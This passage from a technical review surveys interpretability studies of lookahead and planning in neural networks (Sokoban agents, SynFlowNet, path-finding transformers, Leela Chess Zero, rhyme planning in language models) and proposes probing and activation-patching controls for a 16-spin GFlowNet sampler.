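Targets A and B, the three-bit examples that share a first-step probability of 0.75, rule out this explanation. The flows through 10 and 11 are 2 and 22 under A but 12 and 12 under B, so the logarithm of their ratio is 2.40 for A and 0 for B. A network needs only their total, which is 24 under both targets, to choose the first digit. A probe that can tell A from B at the first step has therefore found information beyond what the output requires.

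It is easy to make such pairs with spins, because the field on spin 1 changes the first step without changing what follows it. Let $Z_+$ and $Z_-$ be the summed rewards of the configurations that start with +1 and −1, leaving out the factor that comes from the field $h_1$ on spin 1. If $p$ is the probability that spin 1 is +1, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{2h_1}{T}+\log\frac{Z_+}{Z_-}.$$

For any couplings and other fields, the experimenter can choose $h_1$ so that the right-hand side equals $\log 3$, which makes $p$ equal to 0.75. Doing this for the row of three spins, once with a field of −2 on spin 3 and once with +2, gives the following pair.

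| | Field of −2 on spin 3 | Field of +2 on spin 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Field needed on spin 1 | 1.10 | −0.55 |
| Probability that spin 1 is +1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Probability that spin 2 is +1, if spin 1 is +1 | 0.50 | 0.9997 |
| Probability that spin 2 is +1, if spin 1 is −1 | 0.0003 | 0.50 |

The same adjustment works for 16 spins with random couplings. When every target in the set has the same correct first step, a probe given only that step's probability must score 0. A real sampler's outputs will vary a little around 0.75, so the experimenter should also train a probe on those outputs alone and confirm that this probe predicts nothing.

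### Why the raw input needs its own probe

The two targets in the table also differ in their input. The field on spin 3 is −2 in one and +2 in the other, so a probe given only the couplings and fields could tell them apart. The first layer of any network passes these numbers on, so a probe on the activations will detect them whether or not the network has computed anything from them.

Matching the first steps can even create a new shortcut. If $p$ is always 0.75, the formula gives

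$$\log\frac{Z_+}{Z_-}=\log 3-\frac{2h_1}{T}.$$

In the matched set, probing for the left-hand side is a poor test of lookahead, even though this quantity compares the total value of everything that could follow each first step. A single number in the input, $h_1$, determines it exactly. A linear probe on the raw input would therefore score 1, and a probe on the activations could do the same if the network merely copied $h_1$.

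For a fair comparison, the raw-input probe should receive all 120 couplings and 16 fields, even if the activation probe receives only one token's activations, because those activations may contain information from all the other tokens. The comparison should include a small nonlinear probe on the raw input as well as a linear one, because the influence of spin 12 on spin 1 depends on products of couplings and fields, which a weighted sum of the inputs cannot represent. If the small nonlinear probe does as well as a linear probe on the activations, the network may have computed no more than a few products.

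### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues applied a similar procedure to a network that plays Sokoban. The board is an 8×8 grid with four boxes and four targets, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, a recurrent network in which each of three layers keeps 32 activations for every square of the board. The network runs through its layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The agent learned by trial and error over 250 million moves.

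For every square, they probed for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". They took the labels from the rest of the episode, so the labels describe what the agent went on to do.

A 1×1 probe received the 32 activations of a single square and had 160 weights. A 3×3 probe also received the activations of the eight surrounding squares and had 1,440 weights. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes, or about 107,000 moves, and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. Baseline 1×1 and 3×3 probes received the raw board instead of the activations.

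The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's answers that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. The macro F1 averages them over the four directions and "never", so that the most common answer doesn't dominate. Averaging the published scores for the five answers gives these results:

| Quantity and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
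| Agent's next approach, 1×1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next approach, 3×3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next box push, 1×1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

For the agent's approach, the 1×1 probe on the raw board predicted "never" almost everywhere and was right in 83 per cent of those cases. Plain accuracy would have made this useless probe look good. Widening the probe improved its predictions much more on the raw board than on the activations, which suggests that the network stores most of its information about a square's future at that square.

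The raw-board baseline is weaker than the gap suggests, because a 3×3 patch contains nothing about distant walls and boxes, whereas the activations at one square can depend on much of the board. Even an untrained network of this type spreads information from square to square. The training history partly addresses this objection. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million moves for the first 50 million moves and trained new probes on each copy. The scores rose mainly near the start of training, and as they rose, the agent began to solve additional levels when it had extra time before its first move. However, the labels depend on how the agent plays, so they also changed during training, which makes these copies only a rough substitute for an untrained control.

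When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at a time. In some levels the agent first planned to push two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. In others it replaced a short but impossible route with a longer one that worked. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route during play, the decoded plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the plan changed in some levels but not in others. These are selected examples from levels designed to make plans easy to see, so they don't show how often the agent revises its plans.

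Two experiments measured plan formation more systematically. In the first, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 ticks to compute before it could act. In all three layers, the decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour better as the ticks went on. In the second, a box stood beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lay at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. To solve at least half of the levels with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent had to stand still for 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps respectively. In examples with the longest corridors, the decoded route grew backward from the far end, and the agent's plan for the first box changed when the route reached the mouth. Part of the delay may be the time information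 needs to cross the board, but that alone would not explain why a route appears along the way.

Finally, Bush and colleagues used the probes to steer the agent. A probe has one list of weights for each possible answer, and adding the list for "never" to a square's activations should make the network treat that square as one it will not use. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for one box. In each level, they added the list for "never" along the short route and the list for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success if the agent then solved the level using the long route, which it would not normally do. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random lists of similar size.

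| Layer | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for the agent's path are strong in every layer, while those for the box's route are convincing in layer 3 but much less so in layer 1. Probes with random weights worked surprisingly often, and their success rates on the agent's path had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points. Evidently, some disturbances of the short route are enough to divert the agent, so the 56 per cent in layer 1 is weaker evidence than it would seem without this comparison.

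An experimenter could apply most of this design to the 16-spin sampler. Tokens replace squares, and layers replace ticks because a simple sampler starts each step afresh. Instead of arrows, the probe predicts the probability that each undecided spin will be +1 after each possible first step. If the sampler searched in stages, these predictions should become accurate at different layers for different spins, with accuracy perhaps spreading through the strongest couplings.

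### What an untrained GFlowNet already contains

A S and colleagues probed SynFlowNet, a GFlowNet that builds molecules from purchasable ingredients through known chemical reactions. Its reward was a standard drug-likeness score that combines several chemical properties. They passed 32,054 molecules through the trained network, recorded 256 activations for each, and trained linear probes to predict eleven properties from them. Seven were numerical: drug-likeness, molecular weight, size, polarity, lipophilicity (how readily it dissolves in fat), flexibility and ring-based complexity. The other four were the presence of boron, a halogen, an aromatic ring or a urea group.

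The probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.996 for size and 0.59 for drug-likeness, and detected halogens almost perfectly. When A S and colleagues shuffled the labels for the yes-or-no properties, the probes did no better than chance, so the scores did not come from memorization.

As a raw-input control, they next trained the same probes on standard chemical descriptors, such as counts of atoms and rings, instead of the network's activations. The network's largest lead over the descriptors was 0.036, for complexity. The descriptors did better on four properties, including drug-likeness. But in a stricter test, where no core structure appeared in both the training and test sets, the descriptors' score for drug-likeness fell from 0.612 to 0.568. The network's score barely changed, which put it ahead by 0.019. On its own, this result might suggest that the sampler had learned some chemistry that the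 descriptors missed.

The untrained control made that conclusion hard to support. A S and colleagues built a network with the same architecture but random weights, passed the same molecules through it, and trained the same probes on its activations. On every property, its score was within 0.036 of the trained network's. For drug-likeness, the untrained network scored 0.581 and the trained one 0.586, a difference well within the variation between probe runs. For size and weight, the untrained network did slightly better.

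This can happen because random layers preserve information about the input while mixing it in many different ways. With 256 mixtures, a linear probe can often find a combination that predicts the property. With spins, an untrained transformer would likewise combine couplings and fields into random nonlinear features, some of which would correlate with the flows two steps ahead. An untrained control is therefore a stricter test than a linear probe on the raw input, and a study of lookahead needs both.

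The study is limited as evidence about GFlowNets. All its results come from one training run. A S and colleagues used a single random initialization for the untrained network and did not repeat this control under the stricter test. Only the trained network's saved activations remain, so nobody can run new molecules through the network or alter its activations to see whether its choices change.

More importantly for lookahead, every probe predicted a property of the current molecule. The molecule's structure alone determines all eleven properties, including drug-likeness. None of the probes predicted which reactions the sampler might apply next or how drug-like the finished molecules would be. A S and colleagues say that no probe tested how the network selects actions. Training must have changed something that these probes did not measure, because the trained network can build good molecules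 and the untrained one cannot. A probe for lookahead could use the activations for partly built molecules to predict, for example, the average reward of the molecules that the sampler makes from each one.

A S and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the 256 activations as 1,024 features, only about 64 of them active at a time. Some features responded almost exclusively to a single element, such as chlorine or bromine. But most features did not reappear when they retrained the autoencoder from different starting points. The average similarity between the best-matching features of two runs was 0.237, compared with 0.214 for random features. A feature that seems to represent a particular future spin therefore needs to recur across several autoencoders, and preferably several samplers, before anyone treats it as a finding.

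### Continuations that the model did not use

Sokoban plans concern what the agent will do, but a sampler that searches must also represent futures it will not produce. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for such futures in small transformers that find paths through graphs. The input lists a graph's connections in random order, and the answer is a path from node 1 to node 2. Each graph has two correct paths that share only their first and last nodes. It also has at least one decoy path, which starts at node 1 and is just as long but never reaches node 2. Correct answers contain four nodes in the short version of the task and six in the long version.

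The researchers compressed all the activations from the input into one of 256 codes instead of training probes. They calculated the mutual information between this code and the paths, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Using only graphs that the model solved, they compared the code's information about the correct path the model did not write with its information about a decoy path. They tested models trained to predict only the next token and models trained to predict two tokens ahead.

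| Training | Short paths: information ratio | Short paths: accuracy | Long paths: information ratio | Long paths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 7.60 | 0.92 | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Two tokens | 6.29 | 0.88 | 1.82 | 0.85 |

All four ratios are above 1, which means that the activations contained more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. The drop from short to long paths is harder to interpret because Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured the two differently. They gave each short path a single code, but for long paths they averaged the information about the individual nodes.

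This is the closest published result to what one would look for in a sampler, but a model could produce it without following either path to the end. A model that has learned to give any correct path should divide its probability between the first nodes of both, so it needs some information about the unused path just to choose its next node, as any accurate sampler would. The goal's only neighbours in these graphs are also the last intermediate nodes of the two correct paths, so a network that only looked up the neighbours of the goal (node 2) would hold information about both correct paths and none about the decoy.

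The same shortcut could explain another of their findings. On short paths, the activations contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backward from the goal. This is possible, but the second intermediate node is also next to the goal. The long paths offer better evidence because they have two nodes that are next to neither end, and the activations kept a comparatively large amount of information about upcoming nodes on these paths too. How far ahead this information extended depended on the task. On sentences from an artificial grammar, it fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens.

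They prefer mutual information partly because a probe's error depends on how much the predicted quantity varies. If the quantity is always zero, a probe predicts it perfectly even though the activations contain no information about it. $R^2$ largely avoids this problem because it compares the probe's error with that of a constant prediction. Mutual information doesn't show whether the network has put the information into a usable form, and the input always contains at least as much information about the quantity as the activations do.

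For samplers, one could combine their comparison of used and unused futures with matched first steps. The experimenter would take targets with the same first-step probability and train separate probes for the flows that follow +1 and −1. A sampler that compares both branches should hold accurate values for each, including the one it rarely takes. Even then, circuit sharing could explain those values, because the network uses them at the second step. To test whether the first step depends on them, the experimenter would have to change the activations, as researchers did with the chess network and with models that write rhymes.

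The table lists the controls that a probing study of the 16-spin sampler should report.

| Control | How to run it | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Raw-input probe | Train a linear probe and a small nonlinear one on all the couplings and fields | The network worked out a quantity that was already easy to get from its input |
| Untrained network | Train the same probes on several networks with random weights | Training produced information that the architecture supplies anyway |
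| Random labels | Give each target a random value of $y$ and use it for every state of that target | The network represents $y$, when the probe has memorized targets that also appear in the test set |
| Output-only probe | Use targets with the same first step and train a probe on the step probabilities alone | The network represents later steps, when the probe has picked up only the present one |
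| Constant prediction | Score probes with $R^2$, or with macro F1 for categories | High accuracy on a quantity that hardly varies shows a representation |
| Unseen targets | Keep every state of a test target out of the probe's training data | The network computes the future of new targets, when the probe recognizes old ones |
| Repeated training | Probe every sampler that passed the accuracy checks | A peculiarity of one training run is a general property of samplers |

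## Changing the activations to test cause

Activation patching is the standard way to test whether a sampler's first step depends on information that a probe has found. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, saves the activations from the second run, and repeats the first run with one saved activation in place of the original, recomputing everything downstream. If the output changes, the output depends on something in that activation that differs between the two inputs.

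### Future moves in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) used patching on Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a network with a tree search, but the paper studied the network alone, which chooses a move in one forward pass. The network has 15 layers, each with separate activations for the 64 squares. Its training resembles a sampler's because it learned to reproduce the results of searches run by an earlier version.

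A strong network can play many positions well by pattern recognition, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where that would probably fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded a puzzle if a much weaker network gave more than 10 per cent probability to any move the player had to find, or if Leela gave any of those moves less than 50 per cent. They also kept only puzzles where the weak network found the opponent's reply, so that there was a single predictable line of play. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

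Each puzzle also needed a second board to patch from. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates by adding or removing a pawn or moving one other piece. They kept a candidate only if it cut Leela's probability for the original best move below 10 per cent while lowering the weak network's log-odds for that move by no more than 0.2. They then chose the remaining candidate that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. The two boards therefore differed in a detail that strongly affected Leela's output but had little effect on the weak network's.

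They then patched one square in one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move (the player's second) would land lowered the log-odds of the correct *first* move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's square in the middle layers, and the first move's square in the late layers.

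Information about the third move must reach the first move's square, and in a transformer, attention heads carry information between tokens. In about 30 per cent of puzzles, the strongest connection in one layer 12 head ran from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting this one connection to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero together had a much smaller effect.

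Other heads have attention patterns that follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with longer solutions, Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of the square where it lands. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles, which suggests that Leela uses the heads to work out what the piece could do from there. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights.

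The evidence is strong because the three methods agree, but it covers a narrow set of positions. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In the remaining puzzles, the effects were weaker and the single connection mattered less than the other 4,095 together. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play, so they did not test whether Leela compares several lines.

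### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, by Diogo Cruz, grouped puzzles by which moves land on the same squares and found that the results depended heavily on the group. Patching the landing square of the fifth move had a clear effect in some groups and almost none in others. A probe could predict the seventh move's square only slightly better than on a random network, so that move seemed to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The layer-12 head also carried information back from the fifth move's square, and it mattered more in positions that led to checkmate. Another head in the same layer was more active when there was no checkmate.

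Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, to which Leela gave roughly equal probability. Patching the square of the third move in line B often raised the probability of first move A, and vice versa. A network that had worked out only one continuation would not behave this way. However, the output layer turns the scores of all legal moves into probabilities that add up to 1, so anything that lowers B's score also raises A's probability. Two separate lookaheads, one for each line, could therefore produce this result. The layer-12 head's behaviour fits that explanation, because it carried information along each line independently.

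Patching may fail to detect information that the network uses. Probes could read the opponent's moves from the activations, but patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect. Cruz suggests that the network may use this information in a distributed way that patching one square at a time would miss. He also says he cannot determine whether the network truly plans or relies on sophisticated pattern matching.

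### A lookahead mechanism that the output overrides

A network can also look ahead correctly and still make the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed Leela's activations at each layer directly into its output layers, skipping the layers in between, to see which move it would have chosen at that layer. In thousands of puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output.

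Repeating the chess experiments on 8,648 forgotten puzzles gave similar though somewhat weaker results. The third move's square still mattered, the same connection in layer 12 still carried information back, and probes could decode the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. The lookahead appeared to work, but the late layers favoured safer moves. This preference is sensible in most games, but it leads to mistakes in puzzles because the solution is often a sacrifice.

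To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues used steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations instead of copying them from another run. Reducing the weight that layer 13 gave to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. The result supports their explanation, but the intervention was not very specific. On a general set of puzzles, it also led Leela to solve about a third of those it had not solved at any layer, and to fail 129 that it had got right.

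In a sampler, such an override would distort the step probabilities, so the sampler would probably fail its accuracy checks. A sampler that fails them could therefore still contain a working lookahead mechanism. Reading the step probabilities at every layer, as Sandmann and colleagues did with chess moves, would show whether they were correct at an early layer.

### Rhymes that a model encodes but does not use

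The best evidence that a network can encode something about the future without using it comes from work on language models. Much of this work follows Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a first line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" at the end of the first line, the model wrote a different second line, which ended in "habit".

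Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, wanted a simpler test that would work on many models. They averaged the activations at the end of first lines from one rhyme family, such as words in "-ight", and subtracted the average for another family. They then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it wrote a new couplet. One metric is how often the second line ends in the new rhyme. For another, they removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model supply the last word again. If the remaining words prepared for the rhyme, the model should still choose a word with that rhyme more often than chance, and all 23 models did. Maar and colleagues conclude that models with as few as one billion parameters plan implicitly.

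Ma and Rui reached a much more restrictive conclusion in *Where's the Plan?*, mainly because they treated the last word of the first line and the line break after it separately. Maar and colleagues steered each model at whichever position worked best, and the last word was one of the options. A model can attend to that word whenever it needs a rhyme, so changing the activations there is almost the same as changing the prompt. The line break is a better place to look for a plan, because any rhyme information there must have come from somewhere else.

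Ma and Rui tested 14 models. In the larger ones, probes predicted the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the next token. Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a first line with a different rhyme and counted how often the second line took the new rhyme.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
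| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

These figures come from patching all layers at once. Only the largest Gemma model depended on the line break, and none of the ten models missing from the table exceeded 7 per cent at that position. When Ma and Rui patched that Gemma model one layer at a time, the effect moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. They used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast is too large to be explained by the small sample.

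Even the Gemma result is incomplete evidence of planning, because Ma and Rui measured the rhyme but not whether the words before it had changed to suit it. Hanna and Ameisen looked for such changes in the Qwen-3 family and found little sign of them in couplets. When they steered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, but the words leading up to it suited it no better than the words the models had written without steering.

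They had more success with a task in which one word depends on the next. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" because "accountant" follows. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Those with 4 and 8 billion did better, and the 14-billion model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. Turning off the features for the planned word made the model less likely to choose "an" correctly, and multiplying those features by five corrected many wrong answers. Cases that needed "a" barely changed, presumably because "a" is more common and the model can choose it by default.

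The "accountant" features promote "an" in the output mostly through intermediate features, such as ones that promote "a" or "an", rather than directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the same "accountant" features while holding the model's other features at their original values, and the effect became much weaker.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* gives a rough idea of how often a model meets the strict criteria described earlier. Nainani and colleagues tested the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 on the carrot couplet. The model correctly completed the rhyme with "habit", but the features for that word affected the output only just before the model wrote it, so they classify this as improvisation. Among 60 programming tasks that the model solved, they could identify planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. In one case of planning, the model was about to write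 a comma because it would later need the number 1 to sort a list by its second column. When they suppressed the feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead.

The comma and the word "an" resemble a sampler's first step more than the rhymes do, because in both cases changing a representation of something later alters the model's current choice.

### Exact predictions for a sampler

The simplest patching experiment uses targets A and C, the three-bit examples that differ only in the reward for 111, which is 21 in A and 5 in C. If a probe has found an activation in the first pass that varies with this reward, the experimenter can run the sampler on A, replace that activation with its value from a run on C, and measure the new probability that the first bit is 1. If the first step uses the activation as the flow formula requires, the log-odds of a first 1 should fall from $\log(24/8)=1.10$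 to $\log(8/8)=0$.

In chess, unlike in the sampler, nobody knows how far the log-odds should drop when Leela loses its information about the third move. The drop of 1.88 is large compared with 0.55, but a drop of 0.5 or 4 would have been just as compatible with lookahead. In the sampler, a drop of 0.3 would mean that most of the effect travels by another route or that the activation carries only part of the reward. A drop of 2 would mean that the patch had damaged something else.

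Log-odds are a better measure here than probabilities. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. Dividing each effect by the change in the network's output when the whole input switches from A to C also helps, because 1 then means the patch reproduced the full effect. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses a similar scale. But the experimenter should also report the exact prediction, because a network that responds too weakly to the input could still score 1.

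A match with the prediction for targets A and C doesn't prove lookahead. An activation that carries only the total flow $F(1)$, with no information about any particular string, would also lower the log-odds to 0, because the total falls from 24 to 8. The experimenter can distinguish the possibilities by patching from three new targets, D1 to D3, which again give a reward of 2 to every string that starts with 0. The last three columns show the log-odds expected on target A after the patch, depending on what the activation carries.

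| Patch from | Rewards of 100, 101, 110, 111 | Activation carries $R(111)$ | Activation carries $F(11)$ | Activation carries $F(1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D1 | 17, 1, 1, 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| D2 | 1, 1, 17, 5 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| D3 | 9, 1, 1, 21 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.39 |

D1 and D2 have the same correct first step as A. If patching from either of them changes the first step, the activation must carry something more specific than the total. D3 is a control for the completion 111, which has the same reward in D3 as in A, so a change would show that the activation also carries something else.

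With 16 spins, the predictions come from the same kind of sum. Suppose the second target differs from the first only in the field on spin 12, which is larger by $\Delta$. Let $q_+$ be the probability that spin 12 ends up as +1 in the first target if spin 1 is +1, and let $q_-$ be the same probability if spin 1 is −1. The correct log-odds of spin 1 then change by

$$\log\frac{q_+e^{\Delta/T}+(1-q_+)e^{-\Delta/T}}{q_-e^{\Delta/T}+(1-q_-)e^{-\Delta/T}}.$$

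If spin 12 behaves the same after either first step, $q_+$ equals $q_-$ and the predicted change is zero. The more the first step affects spin 12, the more a change in spin 12's field should affect the first step. The experimenter can calculate the predicted change for thousands of unseen targets and plot the measured effect of each patch against it. If all the influence passes through the patched activations, the points should lie along a line with a slope of 1.

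### When a patch misleads

The two inputs may differ in ways that would also affect a short-sighted network. The chess study used a weak network to guard against this, and for spins the experimenter can use the rule that ignores everything beyond a few steps. The experimenter keeps only pairs of targets for which that rule gives nearly the same first step but the exact answers differ by, say, 1 in log-odds. A sampler with a single layer could serve as a second filter, since it might detect shortcuts that the rule doesn't use. Any conclusion then applies only to pairs that pass, so the experimenter should report how many did. In the chess study, about one puzzle in 40 passed.

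Patching can also put the network into a state that no real input would produce. Setting activations to zero is most likely to do this, but *reward-lens* warns that ordinary patches can too. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares adding random noise to the input with swapping in a different valid input. The swap has the advantage of supplying a definite alternative answer. In language models, the damage is sometimes obvious. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed features too strongly, the model wrote "the" over and over. A sampler always outputs valid probabilities, so you can't tell from its output that a patch has damaged the pass.

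Ma and Rui ran two controls, replacing the activation at the rhyme word with zeros in one and with an activation from an unrelated sentence in the other. Neither produced the new rhyme, so disturbing the model was not enough to cause it. A sampler allows a further check, because patching the reward of 111 from D1 into a run on A gives the network the rewards of a real target, C. The later activations in the patched run should therefore resemble those in an ordinary run on C. If they differ from those activations much more than two ordinary runs on similar targets differ from each other, the experimenter should discard the result.

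The network may store the same information in several places, so patching one may do little. In the largest Gemma model, patching single attention heads had no measurable effect, and patching the three heads that attended most strongly to the rhyme word had almost none. Patching the top five together changed the rhyme in 46 per cent of couplets. A stricter version, which changed only the information those heads took from the rhyme word, reached 57 per cent, close to the 63 per cent from replacing all the activations at the line break in the best layer. Patching random sets of heads had no effect. An experimenter should therefore patch groups as well as single activations, and compare the groups with random ones of the same size.

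Patching in both directions can also reveal copies. Suppose the sampler stores the reward of 111 twice and uses the larger copy. Changing one copy from 21 to 5 in a run on A leaves the log-odds at 1.10, because the other copy is still 21. Changing one copy from 5 to 21 in a run on C raises the log-odds from 0 to 1.10. If the sampler averaged the copies instead, it would use 13 in both cases, and the log-odds would be 0.69. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes the first direction as a test of whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour, and the second as a test of whether it is sufficient.

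### Effects that only pass on the input

A patch is most misleading when it matches the prediction perfectly only because it changed the input. In the first layer, the token for spin 12 contains the field on spin 12. Replacing that field there is the same as giving the network a different target, so any accurate sampler will change its output by exactly the predicted amount, however it works. Patching the altered square in the early layers of the chess network, or the last word of the line in the rhyming experiments, raises the same problem.

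The experimenter can avoid this problem by changing the input in one place and patching activations in another, as Jenner and colleagues did when they altered one square and patched the third move's square. In the row of three spins from the behavioural tests, for example, spin 3 can affect spin 1 only through spin 2. The experimenter runs the sampler with a field of −2 on spin 3, then replaces only the activations of spin 2's token with those from a run with a different field on spin 3.

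| Field on spin 3 in the second run | Predicted log-odds of spin 1 after the patch | Probability that spin 1 is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (no change) | −1.30 | 0.21 |
| −1 | −0.90 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| +1 | 4.90 | 0.993 |
| +2 | 5.30 | 0.995 |

The patch should have no effect in the first layer, because the token for spin 2 has the same input in every run. If the predicted effect appears in a later layer, information about spin 3 must have moved to the token for spin 2 and been used from there. A patch that merely disturbed the network would be unlikely to reproduce the uneven steps in the table. If there is no effect, information may have passed directly from the token for spin 3 to the token for spin 1, and the experimenter should patch the tokens for spins 2 and 3 together.

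The token for spin 2 might still relay the raw field on spin 3 without computing its effect on spin 2, which also depends on the coupling between the two spins. With a coupling of 1 and a field of −2, spin 3 pushes spin 2 towards −1 about as strongly as a field of −1 applied directly to spin 2. Reversing the signs of both the coupling and the field leaves this push unchanged, but reversing only one reverses the push. No weighted sum of the two raw numbers therefore gives the correct push for all four sign combinations.

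The experimenter can therefore train a linear probe for the push and patch only the part of the activation that the probe reads. The log-odds of the first step should stay the same when both signs change and shift by the full 6.6 when only one does. A sampler that behaved this way would meet all three conditions in the working definition of looking ahead.

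## Telling search apart from other ways of computing the same answer

Suppose patching has shown that a sampler's first step depends on an activation that carries information about spin 12. The sampler therefore looks ahead, but it could do so in several ways. It might compare a few complete configurations, sum over all of them, or recognize a combination of couplings that was common in training. All three algorithms can give nearly the same step probabilities, so the experimenter has to tell them apart by their activations in the middle layers and by their errors.

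### What each algorithm would leave behind

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, list four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of which states can follow which, a rule for choosing which states to expand, and a value for choosing among the resulting plans. If a sampler searches this way, its activations should hold several continuations at the same stage of the forward pass. Each continuation should have its own value, which the experimenter can change without changing the others. Changing a value should affect the current step by the amount the flow formula gives. The continuations under consideration should also change from layer to layer as the network evaluates them.

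The last prediction separates selective search from exhaustive summing, which the definition adopted earlier also counts as search. If the experimenter lowers the value of one continuation in an early layer, a selective search should turn to a different continuation in later layers, whereas dynamic programming performs the same sums whatever the values are.

| Algorithm | What the middle layers hold | Typical error |
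|---|---|---|
| Selective search | a few continuations, each with a value | leaves out completions it did not examine |
| Dynamic programming | totals for groups of completions | none, given enough layers and precision |
| Message passing | a running estimate for each spin | counts some influences more than once |
| Lookup | matches to patterns seen in training | fails on unfamiliar combinations |

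A search that compares only the best completion after each first step can make large errors. In a row of 17 spins with couplings of 1, a temperature of 0.5 and a field of 1 on the last spin only, the correct probability that spin 1 is +1 is 0.77, but this search would give 0.98. The error arises because the search would count only one completion after a first −1, although 17 tie for best. The row can stay at −1 throughout or switch to +1 at any of 16 places. Counting all 17 completions would bring the answer to 0.76.

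In message passing, each spin repeatedly sends each neighbour an estimate of its own direction, computed without that neighbour's messages. On a row of spins, this gives exact answers and amounts to dynamic programming. On a loop, a spin's influence can travel all the way round and be counted again. In a triangle of three spins with couplings of 1, a temperature of 1 and a field of 0.5 on one spin, each of the other two should be +1 with probability 0.72, but message passing settles at 0.87. A network that uses message passing would also revise its estimates from layer to layer, so revision alone is weak evidence of search.

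A sampler with errors this large would fail its accuracy checks, but the small errors of a sampler that passes may be in the same direction. The experimenter can run each algorithm in the table on thousands of targets and check which one's errors resemble the sampler's.

A complete lookup table is implausible for a conditional sampler. If every coupling and field in the row of 17 spins can be +1 or −1, there are more than four billion different inputs. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a shallow network can memorize the answer to every input only if it is exceptionally wide. A lookup of partial patterns, such as a strong coupling next to a strong field, is more realistic. To test for it, the experimenter can keep certain combinations of neighbouring couplings out of training while still including each coupling value. Failure on those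 combinations suggests lookup but doesn't prove it, because Liu and colleagues found that transformers that had learned efficient algorithms also failed on unfamiliar inputs, including sequences of new lengths.

### Sixteen spins in four rounds

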